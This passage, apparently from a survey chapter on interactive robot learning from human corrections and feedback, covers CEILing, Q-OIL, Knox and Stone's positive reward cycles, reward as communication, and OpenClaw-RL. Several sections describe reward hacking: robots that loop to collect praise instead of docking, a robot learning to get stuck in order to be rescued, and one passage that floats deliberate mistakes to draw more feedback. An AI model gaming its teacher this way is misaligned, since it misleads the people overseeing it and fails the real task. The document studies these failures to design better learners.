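*Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* calls corrections promising but little used for robot hands. In the general approach it describes, a robot learns from demonstrations, a person corrects its mistakes, and the robot adjusts its policy to match. A correction thus mainly gives the robot a target action. The survey also cites work in which five combined movements were enough to represent the relevant grasps. The first opens or closes the whole hand, so a teacher could say "tighter" without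 mentioning any finger. For finer work, according to the survey, teachers would need to feel what the robot touches, which few studies have explored.

### CEILing: correcting some steps and judging the rest

*Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) presents Corrective and Evaluative Interactive Learning (CEILing), a method that uses both corrections and judgements to train a robot. The robot is an arm with seven joints and a camera on its wrist. Twenty times a second, a neural network takes the camera image and the joint positions and outputs a small movement of the gripper. The task has no reward function.

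The network first trains for two minutes on ten demonstrations. The robot then makes 100 attempts at the task while a person holds a gamepad. If the arm goes slightly wrong, the person steers it back. If they can't easily fix the error, they press a button to label the robot's behaviour as bad, and the label stays on until they press the button again. The program stores every step with a weight, q.

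| What the teacher does | Action the program stores | Weight q |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the robot alone | The robot's own | 1 |
| Steers the arm | The robot's action plus the teacher's change | α |
| Marks the behaviour as bad | The robot's own | 0 |

Here α is the number of uncorrected steps divided by the number of corrected ones. With 900 uncorrected steps and 100 corrected ones, α is 9, so both groups have the same total weight. Without this adjustment, the robot's own actions would swamp the corrections. The network trains continuously in the background to reduce

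L = −q log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability density that the policy gives to the stored action a in state s. Lowering L makes that action more likely, and a larger q makes the effect stronger.

A weight of 0 removes the step from training. Blame in CEILing therefore only stops the robot from imitating its own mistakes, whereas in convergent COACH it makes an action less likely. Approval is the default, as in SPARC.

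### What the robot lost without each signal

Chisari and colleagues had twelve people, each with five minutes of practice, teach a simulated arm four tasks. They compared CEILing with three methods that each left out part of what CEILing uses. One used only good and bad labels. HG-DAgger used only the corrected steps. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) kept all the steps but had no "bad" button. All four methods started from ten demonstrations.

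| Average success in 100 test attempts | Ten demonstrations, no teaching | Labels only | HG-DAgger | IWR | CEILing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a microwave | 78% | 81% | 74% | 88% | 92% |
| Push a button | 25% | 41% | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Take the lid off a saucepan | 28% | 42% | 71% | 80% | 91% |
| Unplug a charger | 20% | 32% | 66% | 81% | 90% |

Corrections made the largest difference. Removing them lowered success by about 50 points or more in three of the four tasks, while removing the "bad" button lowered it by 2 to 11 points. HG-DAgger, which also discarded the robot's good steps, scored another 9 to 15 points lower than IWR. The most useful judgement was therefore the approval people gave implicitly, by not intervening when the robot was doing well.

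The "bad" button helped most in the saucepan and charger tasks, where teachers marked 7% and 5% of steps as bad, compared with 1% to 2% in the other tasks. Participants said the button helped when they couldn't correct the robot, such as when an object fell off the table or the gripper twisted as it pressed on the lid. Less skilled teachers used the button more and gained more from it.

At most five people taught each task, and the gap between IWR and CEILing was often smaller than the differences between teachers. Still, most people got better results with CEILing. The comparison with labels alone is weaker evidence about evaluative feedback in general, because that method could only imitate the steps people had accepted. The study did not include TAMER or convergent COACH, which learn from blame as well as praise.

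CEILing also outperformed a network trained on 100 perfect demonstrations, which succeeded in 56% to 88% of attempts. In their survey *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) attribute this kind of advantage to where the examples come from. A perfect demonstration never includes a bad grasp, so it can't show the robot how to recover from one. In an interactive lesson, the robot makes its own mistakes and the teacher responds to them.

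The simulated lessons with CEILing took 16 to 21 minutes. On a real arm, 100 attempts took 18 to 41 minutes, including time to reset the objects. In 50 test attempts per task, the arm succeeded 98% of the time at reaching for an object, 78% at pushing a box, 98% at picking up a cube and 80% at pulling out a plug. The teacher had corrected only 3% to 16% of the steps and marked 1% to 2% as bad.

IWR scored 90%, 78%, 86% and 78% on the same tasks, so the two methods tied on the box and differed by one attempt on the plug. The researchers didn't test labels alone on the real arm because that method had performed too poorly to be safe.

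### When people step in

CEILing treats a correction as a good example to copy. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's corrections are good enough to copy. Eight people supervised a simulated robot in three tasks and took over whenever they wanted. The researchers then used separately trained policies and action values to judge what the people had done.

People usually stepped in because the robot had stopped making progress or was getting further from its goal, not because of one bad action. The robot's latest action was about as good just before they took over as at other times. Their corrections were worse than their demonstrations, and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned. For example, a person might guide the gripper to the left side of an object when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. Either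 grasp can work, but a mixture of the two may not.

These findings raise problems for two common ways of using an intervention. HG-DAgger treats the person's action as a target, so the robot copies the action's flaws. RLIF treats the intervention as a sign that the robot's previous behaviour was bad and gives a negative reward to the states just before the intervention. But if the robot has been stuck for several seconds, it may have gone wrong earlier than that.

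Q-OIL treats a correction as a suggestion worth exploring. The robot learns from an environment reward for completing the task, and every step the person controls earns a small bonus, b. In ordinary Q-learning, this bonus would spread back to earlier steps. Suppose the arm gets stuck beside a bowl and the person moves it, which earns a bonus of 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action that got the arm stuck would gain up to 0.09, so the robot could learn to get stuck to be rescued.

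To prevent this, Q-OIL keeps two sets of action values. One set, Q_task, learns only from the environment reward. The other, which the robot uses to improve its policy, learns towards

r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The bonus applies only to the corrected step, because the value of the next step doesn't include any bonus. As the robot improves, people correct it less often and the bonus matters less. The program also trains the policy to imitate the corrections, but with a weight of only about 0.1, so the environment reward can override poor corrections.

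Four people then tested six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL performed best and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger learned something but relied too heavily on flawed corrections, while RLIF failed to learn in the time available. One person then did all the teaching on a real arm, where the tasks were putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rate on these tasks was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

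Q-OIL also improved a vision-language-action model that controlled two arms. After training, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. When pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the other method in three. That difference in pouring could be due to chance.

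### Corrections as evidence of a goal

Even a correction that isn't the best possible movement can also help a robot work out what the person wants. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

The program learns from each correction in two ways. It treats the correction mainly as evidence of the person's goal, so it compares the person's movement with what the robot had planned to do next, at 30 matching points, and learns a value function that scores the person's movement higher at each one. It also learns a second value function from the robot's movement before the person stepped in, assuming that each moment was worse than the one before.

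The comparisons after the intervention identified the goal well, and much better when the program compared the movements point by point than as wholes. The assumption of steady decline was better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the point-by-point comparisons. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, including with people whose corrections the program had never seen.

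The program had the correct goals during training, and someone stepped in during every movement it analysed. The test therefore doesn't show whether it could detect when a person was content to let the robot continue. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the learned values to control a robot, so it is also unclear whether doing so would reduce how often people need to correct it.

A physical correction can be consistent with several goals. If someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the push also changes the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from the edge of the table. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose letting the person move the laptop instead, in a virtual copy of the scene. The robot repeats the same movement, so only the laptop's position can explain why the person now finds the movement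 acceptable.

In one test, a cup stood beside the laptop and the robot had to learn to avoid only the laptop. None of the four models tested could learn this from corrections to the arm. When the corrections moved the laptop instead, one model learned a preference close to the intended one. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and have yet to test whether other people would think of moving the laptop.

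## What goes wrong when people teach with reward and instruction?

A teacher who rewards every good step can still end up with a robot that never finishes the task. This happens when the robot can collect more praise by repeating part of the task than by completing it, a loop called a positive reward cycle.

### The robot that won't dock

Suppose the delivery robot is in the last stretch of corridor, which has two squares, A and B, with the dock just beyond B. The teacher sends +1 for every step towards the dock, including the last one, and −0.5 for every step back. The trip ends when the robot docks.

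From B, the robot can dock for +1. It can also step back to A for −0.5 and forward again for +1, which returns it to B with a profit of 0.5. With a discount factor of γ, repeating this forever is worth

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor | Value of docking now | Value of looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
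| 1 | 1 | No limit |

The loop becomes the better choice once γ passes about 0.82. At γ = 0.99, docking would outweigh the loop only if the teacher sent about 25 points, and at γ = 1 no finite reward would be enough.

The teacher could also remove the loop by sending −1 for every step back. Rewards calculated from a fixed score for each state, which leave the best policy unchanged, cancel out around a loop automatically. But a person who judges one step at a time has no particular reason to make the rewards add up to zero, and most people praise more than they blame.

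### How often teachers create such loops

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone tested how much trouble these loops cause. They took models of 19 people's feedback from earlier Mountain Car lessons and used each model's predictions as the reward for a reinforcement learning agent. The agents made 4,000 attempts at the hill at each of several discount factors.

With a discount factor of 1, all 19 agents ended up failing to reach the top within 400 steps, the worst possible result. With a factor of 0.99, 18 failed. Yet every agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt with a factor of 1 than with a factor of 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained with a factor of 1, and all five were going round in circles.

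The teachers had given this feedback to short-sighted TAMER agents and might have taught a far-sighted agent differently. So in a second experiment, 42 people each trained a simulated robot live, and each robot used one of five discount factors. The robot had to find its way through a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. It learned to predict the teacher's reward, as TAMER does, and planned ahead using a complete map of the maze. Each lesson ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

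The robots did worse as the discount factor rose. Significantly more robots reached the goal five times with a discount factor of 0 than with 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. In 35 of the 42 lessons, the learned reward contained at least one positive reward cycle. Half of the people who mostly blamed the robot also created such a cycle.

Teachers tried to adapt. Most of those whose robots had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 sent more blame than praise, and one person whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Robots that never reached the goal had received more praise relative to blame than successful robots with the same discount factor. The groups had only seven to ten people each, but the result agrees with the test on the 19 models.

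### Short sight and what it costs

The simplest remedy is a low discount factor. TAMER sets it to 0, and Knox and Stone found that every earlier method for learning from human reward had also discounted the future more heavily than usual, though nobody had pointed this out. Sophie's program used 0.75, which is too low to make the corridor loop worthwhile.

A short-sighted robot learns which moves earn approval but nothing about the purpose of the task. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, say that the teacher has to micromanage such a robot. If somebody leaves a box in the corridor, the robot cannot use praise for the usual route to work out a detour.

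Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried a different remedy by changing what happens at the goal. In the usual version of the maze, reaching the goal ends the attempt, so the robot gets no more praise. In their continuing version, the robot returns to the start and can keep collecting rewards that count towards its total.

If the robot in the corridor returns to A whenever it docks, the task never ends. Docking repeatedly then earns +1 on every step, for a discounted total of 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 2.11 for the loop. At 0.99, the totals are 100 and 24.6. A general habit of praising also does less harm in a continuing task. If a teacher adds 0.3 to every reward, all of the robot's options gain equally, but in a task that ends, the extra reward favours taking longer.

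In a new experiment with 107 people, robots learned the continuing version about equally well at every discount factor below 1. Knox and Stone then tested the successful robots by starting each one from ten squares off the best route. Of the 19 trained at 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten squares. When an obstacle blocked the best route, nine of those 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none below 0.9. The test with different starting squares is harder to interpret, because robots with different discount factors may have visited different squares during training.

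So far-sighted learning can teach a robot something about the goal, but this version relied on very thorough planning. The program updated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step. In a building with millions of states, a program has to concentrate on those near the robot. When Knox and Stone tested such a planner in the continuing maze, the robot took 272 steps on average to first reach the goal, compared with 93 with the full planner.

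They suspect that praise caused this problem too. All values started at 0, and praise raised the values of the squares around the robot. Distant squares stayed at 0 and looked worse, so the robot stayed in the area it had already visited.

In a task with an end, teachers could avoid loops by giving only blame, since the robot would then finish as soon as possible. That works only if every ending is good. Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was, so that constant blame would teach the robot to head for the pit. With the full planner, the robot again did far better in the continuing version of the task than in the version with an end (p < 0.0001 for reaching the goal ten times).

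In the version of the task that ends, the planner that looked mainly at nearby squares did better than the full planner, probably because it was worse at finding loops. Improving a robot's planning can therefore make its behaviour worse if the reward doesn't match what the teacher wants. Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learning for current applications, and recommend tasks with no end for research into more capable learners.

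### Is reward a payment or a message?

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) used positive reward cycles to test whether people intend reward as an incentive or as a message that an action was right or wrong. In such a cycle, a learner can keep collecting reward by repeating the same loop of actions. People should avoid creating these cycles if they intend reward as an incentive, but they have no reason to if they intend it as a message.

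Their virtual dog started in the bottom left corner of a grid of nine squares. It had to follow a path up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, without entering the garden that filled the other four squares. In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs make one move. They responded to each move on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The researchers converted these responses to numbers from −1 to 1.

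They then added up each person's responses over a six-step loop up the path and back through the garden, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Ho, Cushman and colleagues published a fuller analysis of these data, with further experiments, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). They report that 35 of the 39 people thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Most people therefore created a loop that, by their own account, a dog would probably enjoy.

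In two more experiments, each person taught a single dog over several days. The dog followed a script that made it appear to improve, and near the end it walked the loop.

| What people judged | Number of people | Average reward for the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Single moves by 24 dogs | 39 | +1.20 |
| One dog, after two perfect days | 37 | +0.67 |
| One dog, after seven perfect days | 41 | +0.19 (not significantly different from 0) |

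The type of reward made no clear difference. Another 80 people repeated the first experiment using either only physical responses, such as a shock or a biscuit, or only verbal ones, such as scolding or praise. In both groups, about nine in ten created at least one loop they thought the dog would find worthwhile. People also trained learning programs that did respond to their feedback. Ho and colleagues conclude that the strong tendency to use reward as a message held across all the experiments.

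A standard reinforcement learner misreads such messages because it adds them up. In the corridor, praise for stepping from A to B was supposed to mean "forward is right at A", and blame for stepping back meant "back is wrong at B". The learner records a profit of 0.5. Ho and colleagues describe an alternative that treats each signal as evidence about the behaviour the teacher wants:

P(target behaviour | history) ∝ P(target behaviour) × the product of P(each signal | situation, action, target behaviour)

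Repeating the loop makes this learner more certain that forward is right and back is wrong, so it docks. Advise, which treats verdicts as evidence that may be wrong, works the same way.

In the first experiment, 15 people mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, but 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. A learner that took their praise to mean "this move was correct" would conclude that walking in either direction along the path was correct. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" first, or may have expected the dog to recognise path and garden as types of ground.

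Related work on punishment also supports the idea that people use feedback as a message. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval without harming the offender to work as well as one that does harm. These studies measured what people intend and expect. Whether a robot learns better by treating reward as a message depends on whether it assumes the right one.

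### What silence means

A teacher who gives no feedback may still be telling the learner something. Someone who trains a dog with treats may give nothing when it makes a mistake, while someone who only scolds may give nothing when it behaves correctly. TAMER learns nothing from silence, and SPARC treats it as approval. Loftin, Peng and colleagues tried to work out what silence meant for each teacher in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015).

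Their model has three numbers. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action they consider right with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one they consider wrong with probability μ⁻. This gives

P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

Suppose the robot is at its three-way junction, each exit is equally likely to be correct, and ε is 0.1. The robot turns right and the teacher does not respond.

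| Teacher's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Chance of silence if right was correct | Chance if it was wrong | Probability that right is correct, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises good actions, ignores bad ones | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% | 82% | 10% |
| Blames bad actions, ignores good ones | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% | 18% | 69% |
| Responds to almost everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 33% |

A teacher's silence can therefore be strong evidence for or against an action, depending on the teacher's habits. A robot that assumes the wrong habit learns the opposite of what the teacher meant.

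Loftin and colleagues' first algorithm, SABL, applies these probabilities after every action and takes the action that is most likely to be correct, but the designer has to specify the teacher's habit. The second, I-SABL, infers it. If the teacher has clearly approved of certain actions and rarely goes quiet after them, silence elsewhere is probably disapproval. I-SABL alternates between two steps until its answer stops changing:

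1. Given the current guess about which actions are correct, work out how well each possible pair of μ⁺ and μ⁻ explains the teacher's signals and silences.
2. For each situation, choose the action with the highest value of α × (praises − blames) + β × (silences).

The weight α is positive, while β is positive if silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval.

Loftin and colleagues studied people's teaching habits by asking them to train a virtual dog to run towards a rat that could appear at 12 points around the screen. They classified each teacher by whether the teacher responded to more than half of the dog's correct actions and more than half of its incorrect ones. In 125 of the 227 sessions with volunteers, teachers mostly ignored mistakes. They responded to both kinds of action in 93, mostly ignored correct actions in only six, and rarely responded at all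 in the other three.

Paid online workers behaved differently from the volunteers. In 519 sessions with a dog, robot, snake or arrow as the learner, the workers responded to both correct actions and mistakes in 446 (86%) and mostly ignored mistakes in 59 (11%). Some of the volunteers came from dog-training communities, including a group devoted to positive reinforcement, which may explain part of the difference. The meaning of silence varies too much between groups to interpret it by one fixed rule for everyone.

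The remedy worked in a simple task. Loftin (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, reports that both algorithms learned from people faster than algorithms that treated feedback as numbers. Results were similar with simulated teachers, including in tasks where one action affects the next situation. But in the task with people, the rat's next position didn't depend on where the dog had run, and the dog waited for feedback after each move. With a household robot, silence may only mean that the teacher has left the room.

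### When the feedback dries up

The meaning of silence can also change during a lesson. Early on, a teacher may praise every correct turn and ignore mistakes. Once the robot seems to know the way, the teacher stops praising, and silence starts to mean "carry on".

With the first teacher in the table, a SABL robot multiplies the odds that an action is correct by nine after a "good" and divides them by about 4.6 after a silence, so two silences outweigh one "good". I-SABL can revise its estimate of the teacher's habit, but it fits a single habit to the whole session.

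People seem to reduce praise over time without stopping completely. In the dog experiments, rewards for correct steps shrank from day to day, but after seven perfect days they were still about 0.43 for the steps before the last one. If people judged by advantage, as convergent COACH assumes, praise for a dog that always takes the same correct step should have fallen to zero.

What happens to a learned habit when the praise stops depends on the algorithm.

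| Learner | How it treats silence | What happens to the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Original TAMER | Ignores it | The habit stays as it was |
| Convergent COACH | As feedback of 0 | The habit stays as it was |
| Knox and Stone's maze robot | As a reward of 0 | The prediction shrinks towards 0 |
| Q-learning with praise added to the environment reward | As no bonus | The effect of the praise wears off |
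| SPARC | As approval | The habit grows stronger |

When silence shrinks a robot's predictions, one mistaken "wrong" can change what it does. If the prediction for turning left is 1 and each silent turn moves it 20% of the way to 0, it is down to 0.11 after ten turns. The robot still prefers left to an untried exit with a prediction of 0, but one mistaken "wrong" now lowers the prediction for left to −0.11, and the robot chooses the untried exit. Before the silence, the same mistake would have lowered the prediction only to 0.6, and the robot would have kept turning left.

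Keeping habits unchanged avoids this, but the robot then also keeps its mistakes. GUIDE uses a network to stand in for the teacher, which continues the feedback but also reproduces the teacher's inconsistencies. Loftin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave less feedback over time, but more when the learner made mistakes. A robot could therefore get more feedback by making deliberate mistakes where they would do little harm, such as taking a wrong turn in an empty corridor, though the teacher might think it had forgotten the way.

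### Wrong and outdated instructions

The TICS simulations showed that frequent wrong instructions can be worse than none. But many instructions are wrong only in certain places. Suppose a teacher has given a robot three instructions at each of ten junctions. The instructions were right at nine junctions, but at the tenth all three sent the robot down a corridor that closed last month. A simple estimate of trust is (correct instructions + 1) / (all instructions + 2). Over all ten junctions, this gives 28/32, or 88%, so a robot with a single trust score keeps obeying at the tenth. If the robot keeps a separate score for each junction, its trust at the tenth is 1/5, or 20%.

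Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) developed a method of this second type in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. It estimates how reliable the advice is in each state from three clues: whether the advice is consistent, whether the advised action looks best in hindsight, and whether the teacher's behaviour suggests uncertainty. They tested it in a simulated grid and in robot sorting tasks with 28 people, where it outperformed a method that used the same level of trust in every state.

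The clues reveal different errors. A teacher who is guessing may hesitate or contradict themselves, but the teacher with the outdated map confidently names the closed corridor every time. The robot can discover that mistake only in hindsight, after following the bad advice at least once, and it needs an environment reward or some other measure of success to do so. Separate scores also give the robot no record in a new place, so it has to rely on its general trust in the teacher there.

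### A robot that works only under orders

Correct instructions can also lead a robot to obey without learning, which is easy to miss during the lesson. Suppose the teacher names the right exit on 80% of visits to three-way junctions, and the robot obeys but learns nothing. On the other visits it picks an exit at random. It takes the right exit about 87% of the time while the teacher is there and 33% of the time afterwards.

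A robot becomes dependent on instructions when they affect only its next action and nothing rewards the result, as when Sophie's players marked an object but sent no praise. A robot may also have learned the route but not how to return to it, because the teacher never let it leave the route.

One remedy is to use instructions to train the robot as well as steer it, as both SPARC and the rule by Rosenstein and Barto do. After most SPARC lessons, Sophie could complete the whole task alone.

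A robot learns to recover from mistakes only if the teacher lets it make some. SPARC makes this easier by showing the teacher each action in advance, but an attentive teacher will still prevent most of the mistakes the robot could learn from. To find out how much a robot has learned, a designer has to test it without instructions and start some of the tests away from the usual route, as Knox and Stone did in the maze.

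### Praise for following an order

If a teacher says "left" and then says "good" when the robot turns left, the praise may be for the route or for obeying. A program that assumes the praise is for the route can count the teacher's opinion of the route twice, once from the instruction and once from the praise.

Suppose the teacher names the right exit 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. When the teacher says "left", the probability that left is correct is 80%. Saying "good" after the robot goes left would raise this to 94% if it were a separate judgement that was also correct 80% of the time. But a teacher who has just named an exit will usually approve of it for the same reason, whether or not it is correct. If the teacher praises the robot every time it follows an instruction, the praise adds no information and the probability stays at 80%.

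You can also learn little about the robot's own policy from such praise, because the teacher chose the action. This matters for convergent COACH, which treats feedback as a comparison with what the robot normally does. People are good at judging a learner's ability from its behaviour. In the dog experiment with seven perfect days, their ratings closely followed the dog's real ability while it was improving (an average correlation of 0.93). But if a robot's correct turns come from instructions, its teacher could easily mistake obedience for skill and stop teaching too early.

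A program can reduce the problem by recording who chose each action. It can then treat praise after an instruction mainly as evidence that it understood the instruction, as TICS does when it learns gestures, and give more weight to praise for actions the robot chose alone. SPARC instead gives a larger reward to actions the teacher orders than to actions the teacher merely allows. That makes sense if naming an action takes more thought than letting one pass, but it also makes a mistaken order harder to unlearn.

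### When the teacher says one thing and rewards another

Suppose the teacher says "left" at the junction, the robot turns left, and the teacher presses "wrong". The robot has stored both signals. If the teacher gives no instruction the next time the robot reaches the junction, its choice depends on the designer's rule for handling conflicting signals.

| Rule | What the robot does next | Main weakness |
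|---|---|---|
| The instruction always wins | Turns left | The teacher can't cancel a wrong instruction with blame |
| The latest signal wins | Takes another exit | One accidental "wrong" cancels a correct instruction |
| Add the signals, one point each | Has no preference | The result depends on the scale |
| Follow the more confident model | Turns left | Blame alone may never be enough |
| Weigh each signal by its reliability | Turns left, but not after a second "wrong" | Someone has to estimate the reliability |
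| Ask the teacher | Waits for an answer | It interrupts the teacher |

The confidence rule can also keep a robot following an instruction however often the teacher blames the action. The rule measures confidence as the gap in probability between the two most probable actions in the model learned from verdicts. If the teacher only blames the left turn, right and forward remain equally probable, so the gap stays at 0 and the robot follows the instruction to turn left until the teacher praises right or forward. TICS partly avoids this because blame also weakens the link between the signal and the action, but a robot with a fixed meaning for "left" would keep turning left.

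Weighing the signals by reliability gives a more sensible result. If the instruction and the verdict are each correct 80% of the time, the weight for left after one "wrong" is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the weight for each of the other exits is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Left still has a probability of 50%. After a second "wrong", this falls to 20%, and the robot tries another exit. If verdicts are correct only 60% of the time, the robot needs six "wrong" verdicts before it tries another exit. The choice of rule therefore matters less than the estimate of reliability. The robot can improve that estimate by checking both signals against the results when it has an environment reward.

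The evidence on these rules comes mostly from simulated teachers. Neither Hsiung and colleagues' experiment nor Larian and colleagues' 2026 analysis included a teacher whose signals contradicted each other. The TICS simulations come closer because they combined wrong instructions with correct verdicts. The 2026 tests of Q-OIL involved people, but the conflict was between flawed corrections and a reward from the environment, which is easier to settle than a conflict between two signals from the same person.

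Some apparent conflicts arise because the robot misunderstands what a signal refers to. The teacher may have pressed "wrong" because the robot scraped the wall on its way left, or may have been reacting late to something it did before the junction. Weighing the signals' reliability more carefully would not resolve either case, but the robot could find out by asking whether the teacher objected to the exit it took or to how it drove.

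## Do language-model agents learn from the same two signals?

When a teacher presses "wrong" at a junction, the robot can't tell whether it chose the wrong exit or drove badly. People who use a language-model agent, a large language model that reads files, runs commands and writes replies on a user's behalf, often explain the problem in the same message. If the agent answers a question about a spreadsheet without opening the file, the user may write "you should have checked the file first". *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this sentence as an example of feedback that contains both a judgement of the last action and an instruction about what to do instead. For years, the main methods of training language models on human feedback used only the judgement.

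### From rewards to preferences

Methods such as TAMER need a person to watch the agent and send a signal for individual actions. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues instead asked people to compare two pieces of an agent's behaviour and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learned to give the preferred behaviour a higher score, and the agent then learned from these scores by reinforcement learning. The usual formula is

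P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. If A scores two points more than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Developers later applied the same procedure to language models by asking people to compare answers.

People can compare two answers without keeping to a consistent rating scale, but the comparison doesn't record their reasons. If someone prefers answer A because the agent opened the file first, the reward model learns only that A was preferred to B. It needs many more comparisons to learn that opening the file made the difference.

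The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges training methods by how much of a person's comment they keep. Preference training is at one end, because it reduces the comment to a single number. At the other end, a model trains on a request, a criticism of its first answer and the improved answer. Early studies trained only on the improved answer. Later ones included the criticism, so that the model could learn which change to make for each criticism.

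### What people say when they can say anything

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied what teachers say when nobody restricts them. In an online game, 104 pairs of people played ten rounds each. One player had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes without knowing their values. The other player, who could see the values, then sent chat messages.

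| Form | Example | Share of rounds | What the learning program reassesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Not a good move" | 63% | The kinds of object the robot just collected |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | 34% | The colour or shape in the message |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | 6% | The kinds of object in that corner |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some rounds contained several forms. Imperative messages here are corrections, since they came after the action. Descriptive messages resemble the declarative sentences McCarthy wanted his advice taker to understand. Teachers mostly described at first and evaluated more as the learner improved. Similarly, the teachers of the simulated drone used happy and frowning faces late in the lesson.

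Sumers and colleagues then built programs that learn from all three forms. Each message gets a sentiment score ζ, positive for praise and negative for criticism, and a list f of the features it refers to. The program looks for feature values w that satisfy

ζ ≈ f · w

Suppose the robot has collected three pink squares and one yellow circle. "Good job" raises the estimated value of both kinds of object, with pink squares gaining three times as much, whereas "Pink squares are good" raises only the value of pink squares. Praise therefore has a credit assignment problem even when its timing is clear, because "Good job" doesn't specify which feature the person liked.

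Another 148 people taught three versions of the program. The best version averaged 42.8% of the highest possible score over ten rounds, close to human learners' average of 44.3%, though the humans had the advantage of seeing their scores. This version treated a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and treated features the teacher didn't mention as unimportant.

In a further test with messages from many teachers, this program scored 58.2% with descriptions alone, 50.4% with evaluations alone and 31.7% with imperatives alone. With all three it scored 52.5%. The test used new layouts, which put imperatives at a disadvantage because an instruction like "top left" may be perfect for one layout but little help in the next.

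Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when an instruction is more useful than a description. If the learner will make H choices after hearing a sentence, the sentence's average value per choice is

(1/H) × value now + (1 − 1/H) × value in an average later situation

Suppose the instruction "go left" earns a robot 2 points on its first choice and 0.1 on each later one, while the description "carpeted corridors are slow" earns 1.5 on the first and 1 on each later one. If the robot makes only one choice, the instruction earns more, 2 points to 1.5. If it makes four, the description earns more, averaging about 1.13 points per choice to the instruction's 0.58.

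People seem to follow this logic. In an experiment, 99 participants advised imaginary tourists who were going to visit one, two or four patches of mushrooms. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting only the patch that both participant and tourist could see, and descriptions for the others. A program that inferred how far ahead the adviser was thinking earned 0.94 points per later choice, compared with 0.79 for one that took each sentence literally. Participants chose their sentences from menus rather than writing their own.

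### How OpenClaw-RL uses a reply twice

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on a user's computer. Wang and colleagues' system, OpenClaw-RL, trains the language model behind it while people use it:

1. The model responds to the user, who then sends another message.
2. A second model, the judge, reads the response and the message and scores the response +1, 0 or −1. Thanks or moving on counts as +1, a request for changes as −1, and an ambiguous message as 0.
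3. The judge also decides whether the message contains a useful correction. If so, it writes hints of one to three sentences, such as "Read the file before answering".
4. The program adds a hint to the original request and calculates how likely the same model would now be to produce each part of its response. The model with the hint acts as teacher for the model without it.
5. After every 16 samples, the program updates the model with both signals.

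The update minimises a single loss, the sum of two terms:

L = L(evaluative) + L(directive)

The evaluative term works on the whole response. A score of −1 pushes down the probability of every token (a word or part of a word), including tokens that were fine. The directive term works on each position separately. For each of the four tokens v that the model considered most likely there, it uses

A(v) = w(v) × [log P(v with the hint) − log P(v without it)]

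where w(v) is the token's share of the probability among the four. The program limits the difference in brackets to between −1 and 1, so that one extreme value can't dominate the update. A positive A(v) makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

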